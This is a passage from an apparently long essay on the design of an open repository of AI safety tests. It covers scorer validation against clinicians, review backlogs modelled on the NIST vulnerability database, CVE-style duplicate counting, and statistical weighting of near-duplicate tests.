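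The organisers probably made the problem worse by selecting questions that leading AI models got wrong, because a model will usually be marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. Suppose 5 of 100 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models correctly answer 90% of the other 95. Keeping only the questions that models fail leaves the 5 bad ones and about 10 good ones, so the share of bad questions rises from 5% to about a third.

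If a hazard repository paid contributors for prompts that make chatbots fail, the easiest way to earn the money would be to submit a test with an unfair scoring rule. The repository should instead pay for tests that pass review, whether or not chatbots fail them.

*HLE-Verified* (2026), a later attempt to check and repair the exam, separates errors in the question, the answer and the worked solution. A reviewer can sort possible errors in the fasting-plan test similarly. The conversation may leave out information a careful reader would need, the scoring rule may give the wrong verdict, or the contributor may have reached the right verdict for a bad reason.

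To check the conversation, the repository could show it to a clinician without revealing the hazard category and ask what a good reply would contain. If the clinician doesn't notice the eating disorder, the clue is too faint. A reviewer can also run a second version that leaves out the mention of the disorder. If a chatbot refuses both requests, it may be avoiding the whole subject of fasting, so passing the original test is weak evidence that it recognises a vulnerable user. If it helps only in the second version, it probably responded to the disorder. The original test is usable in both cases, but its description should not say that a chatbot recognised an eating disorder if it also refuses users who don't mention one.

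Other contributors can help with this work. BIG-bench, a Google-led collection published in 2022, took in more than 200 tasks through public requests on GitHub, where reviewers discussed them. The mathematics workshop used open review on a smaller scale, with all contributors able to see one another's questions and solutions. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* credits the discussions with correcting some major errors. An AI model then checked every question for mistakes and missing information, and the authors rechecked any question that no model had solved. For confidential tests, a small group like this one is a better precedent than BIG-bench, whose tasks were public as soon as they were submitted.

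### Checking the scorer against human judgment

If an AI model will score the fasting-plan test, a reviewer needs to know whether the model's verdicts match those of qualified people. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* suggests starting with 50–100 human verdicts when an AI scorer compares systems, and collecting more if the results are too uncertain. It also warns that ordinary error bars won't reveal a badly calibrated scorer, because they reflect only the chance variation in which items were sampled. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows mathematically that disagreement between scorers adds an error that more test items cannot remove.

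The choice of replies matters as much as their number. If 94 of 100 replies are safe, a scorer that passes everything will agree with the clinicians 94% of the time. The sample should therefore include many unsafe and borderline replies, such as one that suggests skipping late snacks and seeing a doctor. The reviewer should report how many dangerous replies the scorer passed separately from how many safe ones it failed. At least two clinicians should judge the replies independently. If they can't agree, the scoring rule needs rewriting before anyone concludes that the AI is at fault.

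The reviewer should also run the scorer repeatedly on the same replies, which costs very little. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models rate answers to 29 questions 50 times each, and 44.7% of the variation in ratings came from a model rating the same answer differently from one run to the next. Those models are now old and were rating general quality on a scale, so the figure may not apply to a pass-or-fail safety test scored by a current model.

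Different AI scorers can also disagree with each other. MLCommons cites a finding that such disagreement over individual items accounts for 44–61% of the variance in safety evaluation. The finding comes from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026). Messing is affiliated with both New York University and MLCommons.

Messing had three AI models classify 141 items from AILuminate, each a prompt and a system's reply, as safe or unsafe. Each model classified every item eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three randomness settings, which produced 50,760 verdicts. Messing then estimated how much of the variation came from each source. The largest share, 43.9%, came from the models disagreeing about which particular items were unsafe. The wording of the instructions accounted for about 4%, although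 the five wordings were very similar.

The 61% comes from a smaller side analysis, in which three leading commercial models produced 60.6%. The original three scorers produced 23.8% in that analysis, and three open-weight models produced 28.3%. The range "44–61%" therefore combines the main study's result with the highest result from the side analysis and omits the two lower ones. A fairer summary is that the share ranged from about 24% to 61%, depending on the scorers and the analysis.

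The percentages are shares of the variation, not shares of the items. The scorers disagreed on about 6% of the items. The percentages also depend on the statistical method, and one alternative raises 43.9% to 87%. MLCommons' practical conclusion still holds, because the disagreement was concentrated in a small number of items that people could check.

That conclusion depends on disagreement being a sign of error, which the safety experiment didn't test. Messing has some evidence from another subject that it is. Three AI scorers and nine people judged 50 replies about political institutions, and the AI verdicts usually differed most often from the human majority on the replies where those verdicts varied most. The nine people agreed only moderately with each other, so the majority was an imperfect standard. Scorers can also agree and all be wrong, and a repository that sends only disagreements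 to people will miss those cases.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) offers a more refined way to choose cases for human review. It ranks verdicts by how uncertain the scorer is, how far its verdict departs from what the other scorers would predict, and how easily small changes to the input alter the verdict. For the fasting-plan test, a reviewer could start with the replies at the top of the list, then check a random sample of the rest for mistakes the scorers share.

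### Sign-off and the MLCommons plan

At the end of review, someone has to take responsibility for the decision. For the fasting-plan test, that person could be a clinician at the eating-disorder charity, but should not be the test's author. The record should name the people who wrote, ran and checked the test, and list any checks that nobody carried out.

In April 2026 MLCommons published a plan for keeping much fuller records of this kind. It covers who may write prompts for AILuminate, how people review them, and when to replace old ones. Most of the plan had not yet been carried out, and MLCommons expected to build the first working parts during 2026.

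| Part of review | AILuminate version 1.0 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Contracted suppliers wrote the prompts to a specification | Staff, volunteers from member organisations, hired specialists and members of the public with verified identities all go through a documented qualification process |
| Provenance | Suppliers stated a prompt's original language, the type of user it imitates and any use of AI | Each prompt has a record of who wrote it, when, by what method and why MLCommons included it |
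| Difficult cases | People reviewed cases when someone judged it necessary | Qualified people review cases that the AI scorer handles with low confidence |
| Human validation | No measure of overall coverage | MLCommons reports what share of the prompts qualified people have validated, with targets |

The qualification process is probably the most useful addition for an open repository, because it allows public contributions without treating every contributor as equally reliable. MLCommons compares it to Wikipedia's levels of trust but left the details to a later paper, so it is unclear how demanding the process will be. Provenance would also help after a failure. Once JFrog doubted a few SQLite advisories, it could examine everything else from the same GitHub account, and maintainers who discover an invented test will want to check the contributor's other submissions in the same way.

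MLCommons calls its proposed measure of human validation "ground truth density", and the April plan gives no target for it. The measure counts prompts, so it misses disagreements about particular replies, like those in Messing's experiment. A clinician can validate the fasting-plan prompt once, but next year's chatbot may answer it in a way nobody anticipated. If AI scorers disagreed about 6% of the replies to 1,000 tests, people would have about 60 replies to judge for every new system. A repository should report how many of those replies people judged, as well as how many prompts they approved.

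### How many bad tests get through

Even careful review lets some bad tests through, and how many depends heavily on what people submit. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of bad tests and wrongly reject 10% of good ones. If 30% of 1,000 submissions are bad, reviewers accept 60 of the 300 bad tests and 630 of the 700 good ones. The repository gains 690 tests, of which 8.7% are bad.

Now suppose that AI-written submissions, which are easy to produce, raise the share of bad tests to 70%, and that the reviewers are as good as before. They accept 140 of the 700 bad tests and 270 of the 300 good ones, so 34% of the tests they accept are bad, almost four times the earlier share. This assumes that the number of submissions stays the same. In practice it would probably grow too, leaving reviewers less time for each.

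A second review with the same error rates would reduce the 140 bad tests to 28 and the 270 good ones to 243, so about 10% of the accepted tests would be bad. It would also take more work and increase the number of good tests lost from 30 to 57 of the original 300. The benefit would be smaller if both reviewers tended to miss the same faults, as two general editors might with a subtle clinical one. Qualifying contributors could instead reduce the share of bad submissions. If it brought that share back down to 30%, a single review would again keep bad tests below 9% of those accepted.

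A repository can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by secretly submitting tests with deliberate faults, such as a fasting-plan test whose scorer passes any reply that mentions a doctor. Fifty faulty tests would give only a rough estimate. If reviewers caught 40 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. If 70% of submissions were bad, between 22% and 46% of the accepted tests would then be bad.

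## What happens when submissions outrun reviewers

Reviewing the fasting-plan test properly could take a clinician and an engineer several hours. If contributors submit tests faster than people can review them, a backlog forms, and someone has to decide which tests will wait. NIST faced this problem with the National Vulnerability Database, where it fell behind in February 2024, spent two years trying to catch up, and in April 2026 stopped trying to enrich every record.

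### How the NVD fell behind

New CVE records usually reach the NVD within an hour of publication. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes how an analyst enriches a record. The analyst reads and labels the record's references, searches the web for other public information, and picks a weakness type from a shortened version of CWE. The analyst also rates the severity if nobody else has. The analyst then lists the affected products and versions in a standard format that scanning software can read, and an experienced colleague checks the result.

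The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) reports that the database's analysts spent about 80% of their time on severity ratings and product lists. The analysts generally kept up until 2024. They worked for a contractor that could not compete to renew its contract, because the contract was open only to small businesses and a larger company had bought the contractor in 2021. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022, but the contract lapsed in February 2024 with no replacement, and enrichment almost stopped. CISA had also ended its funding, which had supplied about half of the NVD's budget the year before. NIST signed a new contract in May, but the new team did not finish training until November.

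NIST said it would clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. About 13,000 records were waiting at the start of June, and the inspectors calculated that NIST needed to process about 6,200 a month to meet its goal. It had never processed more than 5,000 a month. With every analyst trained and working only on enrichment, it could have reached about 5,300. By the end of 2025, the backlog had passed 27,000.

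NIST accepted the inspectors' recommendations, but its lawyers called the draft report unfair, saying it ignored a cut of about $20 million to NIST's laboratory budget and the rapid growth in CVE submissions. That growth helps explain why NIST never recovered after enrichment stopped in February 2024, though not why it stopped.

NIST was also slow to accept help. CISA began enriching records itself in May 2024, but NIST did not make full use of that work until after March 2025. NIST's system required an analyst to fill in every field before publishing, and could not show that some of the data came from another organisation. By the end of 2025 the two agencies, which used the same contractor, had duplicated each other's work on a record at least 21,000 times.

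### The change of April 2026

On 15 April 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it would enrich only the records that mattered most. Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, to more than three and a half times their earlier level. Even the nearly 42,000 records that NIST enriched in 2025 fell about 6,000 short of the number published. A record now has priority if it meets one of three criteria:

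- The flaw is in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. NIST aims to enrich these records within one business day of their addition to the catalogue.
- The flaw affects software that the US federal government uses.
- The flaw affects "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it, such as software that runs with elevated privileges or controls access to data.

NIST labels other new records "Not Scheduled". It also moved the backlog of unenriched records from before 1 March 2026 into that category. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment, which it will provide as resources allow.

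An unenriched record still has its identifier, description and references. It often has a severity score too, because nearly 80% of CVE Program participants were including one by August 2025. It usually lacks the standardised product list. CISA stopped writing these lists in December 2024, partly because they took so long to write, and NIST became the only government source.

When a record has no product list, users have to find out for themselves which products the flaw affects. A hospital's scanner, for example, may not connect the flaw with the hospital's appointment software, so someone has to read the record and check by hand, or the hospital has to buy the data from a commercial supplier. If the check takes 20 minutes and 1,000 organisations each do it, they spend a total of 333 hours on a job that one NVD analyst could have done once for everybody. Small organisations whose software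 the US government doesn't use are probably affected most.

The Office of Inspector General surveyed the cybersecurity professionals who had signed an open letter complaining about the NVD in April 2024. Three-quarters of respondents said they relied on the NVD less than before the backlog, although 80% agreed that it offered data they could not get elsewhere. Signatories of such a letter are unlikely to be typical users, but these were experts who knew the alternatives.

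### A hundred thousand records

The pressure on NIST soon got worse. *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported a forecast by Jerry Gamblin of Cisco that 2026 would bring 70,135 records. By September, a forecasting site had raised the figure to 96,000. VulnCheck counted 100,222 on 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), while the tracker CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. At its record 2025 pace, NIST would have enriched about 36,500 records by mid-November, a little over a third of the total.

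VulnCheck also found that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws, a share that has stayed steady. That supports NIST's decision to set priorities, because the most urgent records number in the low thousands, although nobody can be sure which records those are when they first arrive.

In August NIST asked the public 30 questions about how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026). It asked which parts of vulnerability management AI could automate and which people should still review (TechInformed, *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database*). It also asked whether today's identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough for that automation (ANSI, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*, 2026).

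Some of the responses went beyond the database. In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek proposed, on behalf of two nonprofit institutes, four structural changes intended to rebuild the whole CVE ecosystem. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Poireault that AI is useful for finding flaws, but that he would not yet trust it to fix them in critical systems.

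CISA published its own plan on 22 September. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, reports that the plan divides quality into four dimensions: governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. CISA suggests measuring how quickly the programme makes governance decisions, how many CNAs are active, how reliably the systems run, what share of records meet defined quality criteria, and how often records need correction after publication. The plan sets no targets or deadlines for these.

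NIST's experience suggests that deadlines matter. It had always told its analysts to enrich exploited flaws first, but had never defined how soon. The Office of Inspector General chose one weekday as a reasonable limit and found that NIST had missed it for 34% of the 226 exploited flaws the office checked. NIST's new rules set a deadline of one business day, so the agency and its users can now see when NIST is late.

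### The arithmetic of a queue

Suppose a test repository receives 300 submissions a month and can review 200. The queue grows by 100 a month, so 1,200 tests are waiting after a year. If reviewers take them in order, a test that arrives then will wait about six months. If the repository raised its capacity by 45%, as NIST did in 2025, it could review 290 a month, but the queue would still grow by 10 a month. To clear the 1,200 tests within a year, it would need to review 400 a month, twice its original capacity.

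A repository that normally keeps up with submissions can also build up a long backlog if reviewing is interrupted. Suppose it receives 300 tests a month and can review 330, but a lapsed contract stops all review for three months. That leaves 900 tests waiting. At 30 extra reviews a month, the repository needs two and a half years to clear them, even if submissions never rise.

Long waits might discourage contributors, which would slow the growth of the queue. But busy experts, such as the clinician who wrote a careful fasting-plan test, would probably give up before people who generate hundreds of tests with AI and lose little by waiting.

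### List first, review later

A queue does less harm if the repository immediately lists tests that are safe to publish but leaves them out of official scores until reviewers approve them. Researchers could then try the fasting-plan test and report problems before reviewers get to it.

Users then need to know how far each test has got in review. NIST's *Vulnerability Status* defines seven labels, including "Awaiting Enrichment", "Undergoing Enrichment" and "Enriched". "Not Scheduled" is especially useful because people who see it know not to wait for enrichment. A repository should adopt a similar label, even though contributors won't like receiving it.

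Labels can also cause confusion when their meanings change. Jericho (2026), in *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability*, noticed that the NVD's "Not Scheduled" count fell from 123,755 on 15 April to 46,788 on 7 May, and asked where the other 76,967 records had gone. They probably went into "Modified After Enrichment", a category Jericho had set aside as irrelevant. NIST had announced that it would move a large group of older records there in batches, and Jericho's figures show several sudden drops of nearly 20,000. Jericho's suspicion was still understandable, because the dashboard had shown inaccurate figures for months in 2025. NIST could have settled the question by publishing the number of records in each batch.

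A single label also hides partial progress. NIST held back finished work because its system required complete records from one source. A test repository that shows each check separately could publish an engineer's trial run of the fasting-plan test immediately, then add an outside charity's clinical review later without redoing the rest.

### How triage distorts scores

When reviewers can't check every submission to a test repository, the order of review decides which tests count towards the score. Starting with the most severe hazards seems sensible, but it also means that tests for those hazards are the first to count.

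Suppose the 300 monthly submissions consist of 100 tests each on weapons, self-harm and fraud. Reviewers have time for 200 and always leave fraud until last. After a year the 1,200 tests in the queue are all about fraud, and the official score contains none. Two chatbots might then have these failure rates:

| Tests | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1% | 4% |
| Self-harm | 4% | 6% |
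| Fraud | 10% | 2% |
| All three, weighted equally | 5% | 4% |
| Weapons and self-harm only | 2.5% | 5% |

On the full set, chatbot B does slightly better. On the reviewed tests, chatbot A appears twice as safe as B, because A's worst results are on tests still waiting for review. It might be reasonable to give weapons more weight than fraud, but the repository should choose the weights openly and explain them, rather than let a shortage of reviewers set the weight of fraud to zero.

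Severity is also hard to judge before review. The Office of Inspector General had pairs of its cybersecurity specialists rate 69 software flaws with CVSS, and the paired specialists chose identical inputs for only eight (12%). Different inputs can produce the same score, and NIST says its analysts get months of training, so NVD scores probably agree more often than that. But a contributor who wants a quick review has a reason to call a test severe. The authority for each hazard should therefore set review priority, and contributors' own ratings shouldn't affect it.

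Reviewing the most requested tests first would distort scores in a different way. NIST favours software that the federal government uses, which suits a US agency, but a repository that favoured popular tests would mostly review English-language tests of well-known harms. A Bengali version of the fasting-plan test might attract few requests and go unreviewed, so a chatbot that fails it badly would keep its good score. Developers could also request reviews of tests that their own systems pass. NIST can accept requests by email more safely because enriching an extra record doesn't make any company's product look better than a rival's.

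A better rule would divide the reviewers' time. Of 200 monthly reviews, the repository might spend 40 on tests based on harm that has happened, the closest equivalent to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. Another 120 could go to tests for the hazards, languages and types of user with the fewest approved tests relative to a published target. The last 40 would go to tests picked at random from the rest of the queue. The split is a guess, but the random reviews are worth keeping because reviewers can find good tests that the other rules miss. If 15 of the 40 are good tests of a harm that the collection barely covers, the repository should change its priorities.

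Targets for broad categories won't remove every distortion. Reviewers could approve the planned number of self-harm tests and still have none about disordered eating, so the larger categories also need targets for their subcategories. Until a subcategory has enough approved tests, the repository should label its score as not covering that subcategory.

### Intake caps and automated review

A test repository can also limit submissions, which CVE can't easily do because every publicly disclosed flaw needs a name. Capping each contributor's submissions may be enough, and it is fairer than capping the total, because whoever submits fastest would use up a shared cap. Suppose one person sends 150 of the 300 monthly tests and 49 others send about three each. A monthly limit of ten tests per person would reduce the total to 160, well within the reviewers' capacity. The repository would need to verify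 contributors' identities to stop people from getting around the limit with extra accounts. It could also raise the limit for people whose earlier tests had passed review.

Automation would help with larger volumes. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes V-etalon, a tool in development that uses AI to help enrich records. NIST also presented early results from an AI agent workflow at a webinar in September. Automation improves speed more easily than consistency. When the Office of Inspector General repeated its severity exercise with an AI model, it found a similar level of disagreement. Automated checks are safest where a mistake is easy to reverse, so the decision on whether a test is ready for listing could be automated, while people decide whether it counts towards a score.

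How much automation would raise review capacity depends on how reviewers spend their time. Suppose they spend 40% of it on formatting, trial runs and other work that software can do, and 60% on judging whether a test measures the stated hazard. Automating all of the first part would raise capacity from 200 tests a month to about 333, if the same people could do either kind of work. The repository could then keep up with 300 submissions a month and use the other 33 reviews for the backlog. Clearing the 1,200 waiting tests at that rate would take three years, so the repository should mark many of them "Not Scheduled" and tell their authors.

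## How duplicate tests are found and counted

Some of the tests waiting for review will be near-copies of tests already in the repository. Three people might independently submit the fasting-plan test in different words, and counting all three would give that scenario triple the weight. CVE has a similar problem when two people report the same flaw or when one report combines several flaws, and its rules determine how many identifiers to assign in each case.

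### How CVE counts vulnerabilities

The main criterion for giving two flaws separate identifiers is whether a developer could fix one without fixing the other. Suppose a photo-sharing program lets strangers open private albums, and also crashes when someone uploads a damaged file. The developer could fix either problem alone, so each should get its own identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules* (2018) explain that this applies even though the developer may well fix both in one update.

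The CVE Program counts flaws that depend on each other as one vulnerability. It now gives the example of a program with two mistakes, which writes past the end of a block of memory only after a number has grown too large for the space set aside for it.

Products that share the same vulnerable code share an identifier, so the React flaw's single record could also cover Next.js. If two companies independently write different code with the same mistake, each product gets its own identifier.

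A CNA often can't tell which case it is dealing with, and the rule it should then follow depends on what is unclear. If it doesn't know whether two flaws in the photo program can be fixed separately, it should assign one identifier. If two brands of router fail in the same way and nobody knows whether they share code, it should assign one to each. This difference makes sense because users of the photo program will look for an update either way, but owners of the second router could miss a record that named only the first.

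CVE used to count vulnerabilities by type. Analysts gave different types separate identifiers and combined flaws of the same type in the same version of a product. Someone who published five such flaws within a day would get one identifier. *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), a report by HSSEDI for the US Department of Homeland Security, argued for replacing this system because the security community had never agreed on what a type was. One analyst might classify a flaw by its cause, another by its effect and a third by the method of attack. Settling the question took research that many people were unwilling to do.

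HSSEDI proposed asking whether flaws were independently fixable. It expected this to cut processing time by about 10%, though records might contain less technical detail. It also proposed that CNAs spend less time investigating shared code. It estimated that CVE's analysts would then miss about six connections between products each year and that some flaws would get several identifiers. HSSEDI was willing to accept some duplicates in return for speed, even though merging them later would make extra work for people who had to update their products.

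### Merging and splitting

The CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, also from 2018, describes how to merge two identifiers for one flaw. The CNA keeps the most commonly used identifier, moves the information from the other record into its record, and marks the other as rejected with a pointer to the one it kept. If both are equally common, the CNA prefers the one used by the most authoritative source, then the one that has been public longest, then the one with the lower number. Today's rules are looser but still require the CNA to reject the redundant record and explain why.

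To split a record that covers two flaws, the CNA keeps the original identifier for the flaw most often associated with it. The other flaw gets a new identifier, and each record has a note referring to the other. When there isn't enough evidence to merge two records, the 2018 procedure allows a note that one "may be the same as" the other.

A test repository could copy most of this. If it merges two versions of the fasting-plan test, the retired identifier should still lead to the surviving test, because old results will use that identifier. The repository should also keep the retired wording, since a chatbot may have passed one version and failed the other.

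### Why "independently fixable" doesn't suit AI models

A software developer can often change a few lines of code and leave the rest of the program alone. An AI developer who trains a model to refuse the fasting plan will also change how it answers other requests, and can't easily predict which ones.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of spillover in tests of ability. They trained Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on half the questions in a benchmark and then tested it on both halves. On the reasoning benchmark MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. On a set of logic puzzles, it rose by 11.5 points on the questions used in training and 6.5 on the rest. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve. The experiment didn't involve hazards, but training a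 model to refuse probably has similar side effects.

If one round of training fixes the failures found by a set of tests, CVE's criterion suggests counting the set as one test. But if the developer used a filter that blocks one exact sentence, each paraphrase would need its own fix, and fifty paraphrases would count as fifty tests. The count would depend on the developer's method, which outsiders rarely know, and could differ for every system tested. A repository therefore needs a definition of duplicates based on the tests themselves.

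### Four definitions of a duplicate

| Two tests are the same if they share | Example of a duplicate of the fasting-plan test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The same conversation with different punctuation | Misses paraphrases |
| Scenario | The user asks for a "seven-day cleanse" without food | Someone has to judge what counts as the same scenario |
| Hazard and method | The user asks for an exhausting exercise plan after mentioning the disorder | Combines tests that a chatbot may answer differently |
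| Pattern of passes and failures | A test about gambling that exactly the same systems fail | Changes with the choice of systems |

In general, duplicates are probably best defined as tests with the same scenario and the same scoring rule. The scoring rule matters because reviewers may also run a version of the fasting-plan test in which the user never mentions an eating disorder. The wording is almost identical, but a reply that fails the original might be acceptable in this version.

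Tests that share a hazard and a method can usefully be grouped together, but they aren't necessarily duplicates. A shared pattern of results is a good reason to compare two tests more closely, but it doesn't prove they are duplicates, because the same six chatbots could fail both a test about gambling and a test about fasting.

### Text matching and embeddings

Text matching is the easiest way to find duplicates. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, includes 200 requests for harmful chemical and biological information. *FUSE* compared every pair of requests by the proportion of eight-character strings they shared. At a threshold of 80%, 38 of the requests were redundant, which left 162 distinct ones. All the redundant requests came from one source, and no two were identical.

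Text matching is much worse at finding paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for programming problems that were equivalent to benchmark problems but worded differently. They then tried the filters that AI developers use to keep benchmark questions out of training data. The best filter caught 6.5% of the duplicates. All the filters together caught 10.9% of the duplicates from one benchmark and 0.6% from another. A repository could use stricter filters, but it would still miss many paraphrases that share few words with the original.

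An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software can then score the similarity of any two texts, usually with 1 as the maximum. Among the closest matches that Spiesberger and colleagues examined, 60–85% of pairs scoring above 0.8 were true duplicates. Software that deleted one text from every such pair would be wrong in 15–40% of cases. It might well delete the version of the fasting-plan test without the eating disorder, since the two conversations are otherwise the same.

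The right threshold also varies. *SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used AI agents to build a safety benchmark from about two million prompts. The agents usually chose a threshold of 0.9, which left too many near-copies, so the researchers lowered it to 0.75. They used a different embedding model from Spiesberger's team, so a score of 0.75 may not mean the same degree of similarity in both studies. A repository should choose its own threshold by having people label a few hundred pairs of its tests as duplicates or not.

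### Comparing results across systems

Two tests may also overlap if the same systems fail both. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) measures redundancy both this way and by comparing text, and reports that each method finds overlaps the other misses. For example, a text filter might not match a request for a "cleanse" with a request for a "fast", even if the same chatbots fail both.

This method needs results from many systems. Suppose six chatbots take 1,000 unrelated tests, and exactly three chatbots fail each test. There are 20 ways to choose three chatbots from six, so any two tests have a 1 in 20 chance of matching. Among the 499,500 possible pairs, about 25,000 would match by accident. With 20 chatbots and ten failures per test, there would be only about three accidental matches. In practice there would be more, because weak systems tend to fail many unrelated tests. The method also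 can't distinguish between tests that every system passes, because their results are identical.

Correlation alone does not show which tests to keep. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) compared 12 benchmarks for AI that deals with the physical world and found that some largely predicted one another's scores while others did not. It notes that a highly redundant benchmark can still be a useful representative of its group, and that a benchmark may look unique merely because its scores are noisy. For example, a badly scored fasting-plan test would correlate with no other test, but that would not be a reason to keep it.

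### Human judgment

People are the best judges of whether two scenarios are the same, but they can't compare every pair. At one minute per pair, checking 1,000 tests against each other would take more than 8,000 hours. Software can instead pick the ten closest matches for each new test, and a person or an AI model can read those.

AI models are fairly good at recognising duplicate tests. Spiesberger and colleagues checked their AI judge against 190 hand-labelled pairs. It recognised at least 96% of the exact copies and fully equivalent pairs. It did worse when one problem was part of another, missing 30.4% of those pairs in one benchmark and 16.5% in the other. It wrongly labelled at most 5.5% of the unrelated pairs as duplicates. At that rate, comparing each new test with ten unrelated ones would produce about one false alarm for every two new tests, which a reviewer could resolve in a few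 minutes.

Reviewers need a rule for cases where they can't tell whether two tests are duplicates, and CVE's two defaults suggest one. A repository can give each test its own identifier, so that neither is lost, but treat them as a single group when calculating scores. If the tests later turn out to be different, the repository can split the group.

### How much duplication there is

Studies of existing safety collections disagree on how many prompts are duplicates, partly because they measure different things. Zhu and colleagues compared four safety benchmarks and found that about 30% of the prompts in each were redundant, rising to 40% in AIR-Bench. Some of this redundancy is deliberate, since newer benchmarks often include prompts from older ones. *FUSE* reports 19%, but it used text matching, which would have missed most paraphrases.

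Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real requests. This is partly expected, because most people ask chatbots about ordinary things, but it also suggests that the two benchmarks cover a narrow range.

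On the other hand, *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that five open safety benchmarks emphasised different harms. One concentrated on privacy, for example, and another on self-harm. Both findings can be true, because a benchmark can cover a subject that others neglect and still contain thirty versions of the same question.

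### How duplicates distort a score

Suppose a chatbot fails 10 of 100 tests, or 10%. Someone then adds 50 paraphrases of one of the failed tests, and the chatbot fails all of them. Its failure rate rises to 60 of 150, or 40%, although its behaviour hasn't changed. A rival company would have a reason to add these duplicates. The chatbot's developer would have a reason to paraphrase a test the chatbot passes, because 50 more passes would lower its failure rate to 10 of 150, or 6.7%.

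Duplicates also make a score look more precise than it is, even when they are spread evenly and don't move it. Statisticians correct for this with a formula from survey research, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to Kish. If *n* tests fall into clusters of *m* related tests, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where *r* is the correlation between results within a cluster. If *r* is 0, the tests are as informative as unrelated ones. If *r* is 1, every test in a cluster gives the same result, so each cluster is worth one test.

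If 1,000 tests fall into clusters of 10 with *r* = 0.5, the effective size is 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182. For a chatbot with a failure rate of 10%, the margin of error is then about 4.4 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for 1,000 independent tests. Even weak correlation matters when clusters are large. Kaur calculates that with clusters of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective size of a benchmark is about 29% of its apparent size.

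Real correlations can be substantial. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated error bars for Anthropic's models with and without allowing for clusters. The MGSM benchmark has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Allowing for clusters made its error 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 and an effective size of roughly 700 instead of 2,500. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for them made the error about three times as large. A repository that translated the fasting-plan test into ten languages should expect a similar increase.

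The formula assumes that all clusters are the same size, and uneven clusters reduce the information in the tests further. *FUSE* estimates that its error bars are 1.11 times too narrow, based on having 162 distinct requests instead of 200. But its largest group has 12 requests, so in a simple average that group counts 12 times as much as a request with no near-copies. If the results within each group always agreed, the error bars would be about 1.56 times too narrow. For uneven clusters, *m* in the formula should be the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by *n*. In the example with 50 paraphrases, *m* is 18, and if *r* is 1, the 150 tests give about as much information as eight independent tests.

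The usual corrections for clustering need about 50 clusters to be reliable, according to a rule of thumb cited in *GYROval*. In simulations, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters directly gave accurate error bars at every sample size tested. If a repository has 100 tests about disordered eating in ten clusters, its maintainers should therefore be cautious about small differences between chatbots' results.

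Duplicates also weaken the evidence from a clean result. If a chatbot passes 1,000 unrelated tests, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such tests is below about 0.3%. With an effective size of 182, the limit is closer to 1.6%. Kaur warns that using the effective size this way gives only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model of the clusters for a published figure.

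Repeated runs of one test also form a cluster. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an old model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would have received a harmful response. A repository should report the number of scenarios, wordings and runs separately.

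### Deleting, linking and down-weighting

Deleting duplicates is simple and avoids running extra tests. It works well for exact copies, but deleting paraphrases depends on error-prone software and loses information about how a chatbot responds to different wordings.

Linking marks two tests as related and keeps both. Every Eval Ever, by Batzner and colleagues, handles test results in a similar way. Its software warns contributors about duplicate records, but each run keeps its own identifier, and researchers decide later which runs to combine. This is suitable for an archive, but an official score also requires someone to decide how much each linked test counts.

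Down-weighting solves that problem by giving each cluster the total weight of one test. In the earlier example, the failed test and its 50 paraphrases would each count for 1/51. If the chatbot failed them all, its failure rate would stay at 10%. If it failed only 34 of the 51, the cluster would count as two-thirds of a failure and the rate would be 9.7%. Deleting the duplicates would give either 9% or 10%, depending on which wording the repository kept.

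When *FUSE* weighted its requests in this way, one model's refusal rate rose from 23.0% to 28.4%, but the ranking of the 12 models barely changed. Weights may therefore matter more for a pass mark than for a ranking, at least when nobody has added duplicates on purpose.

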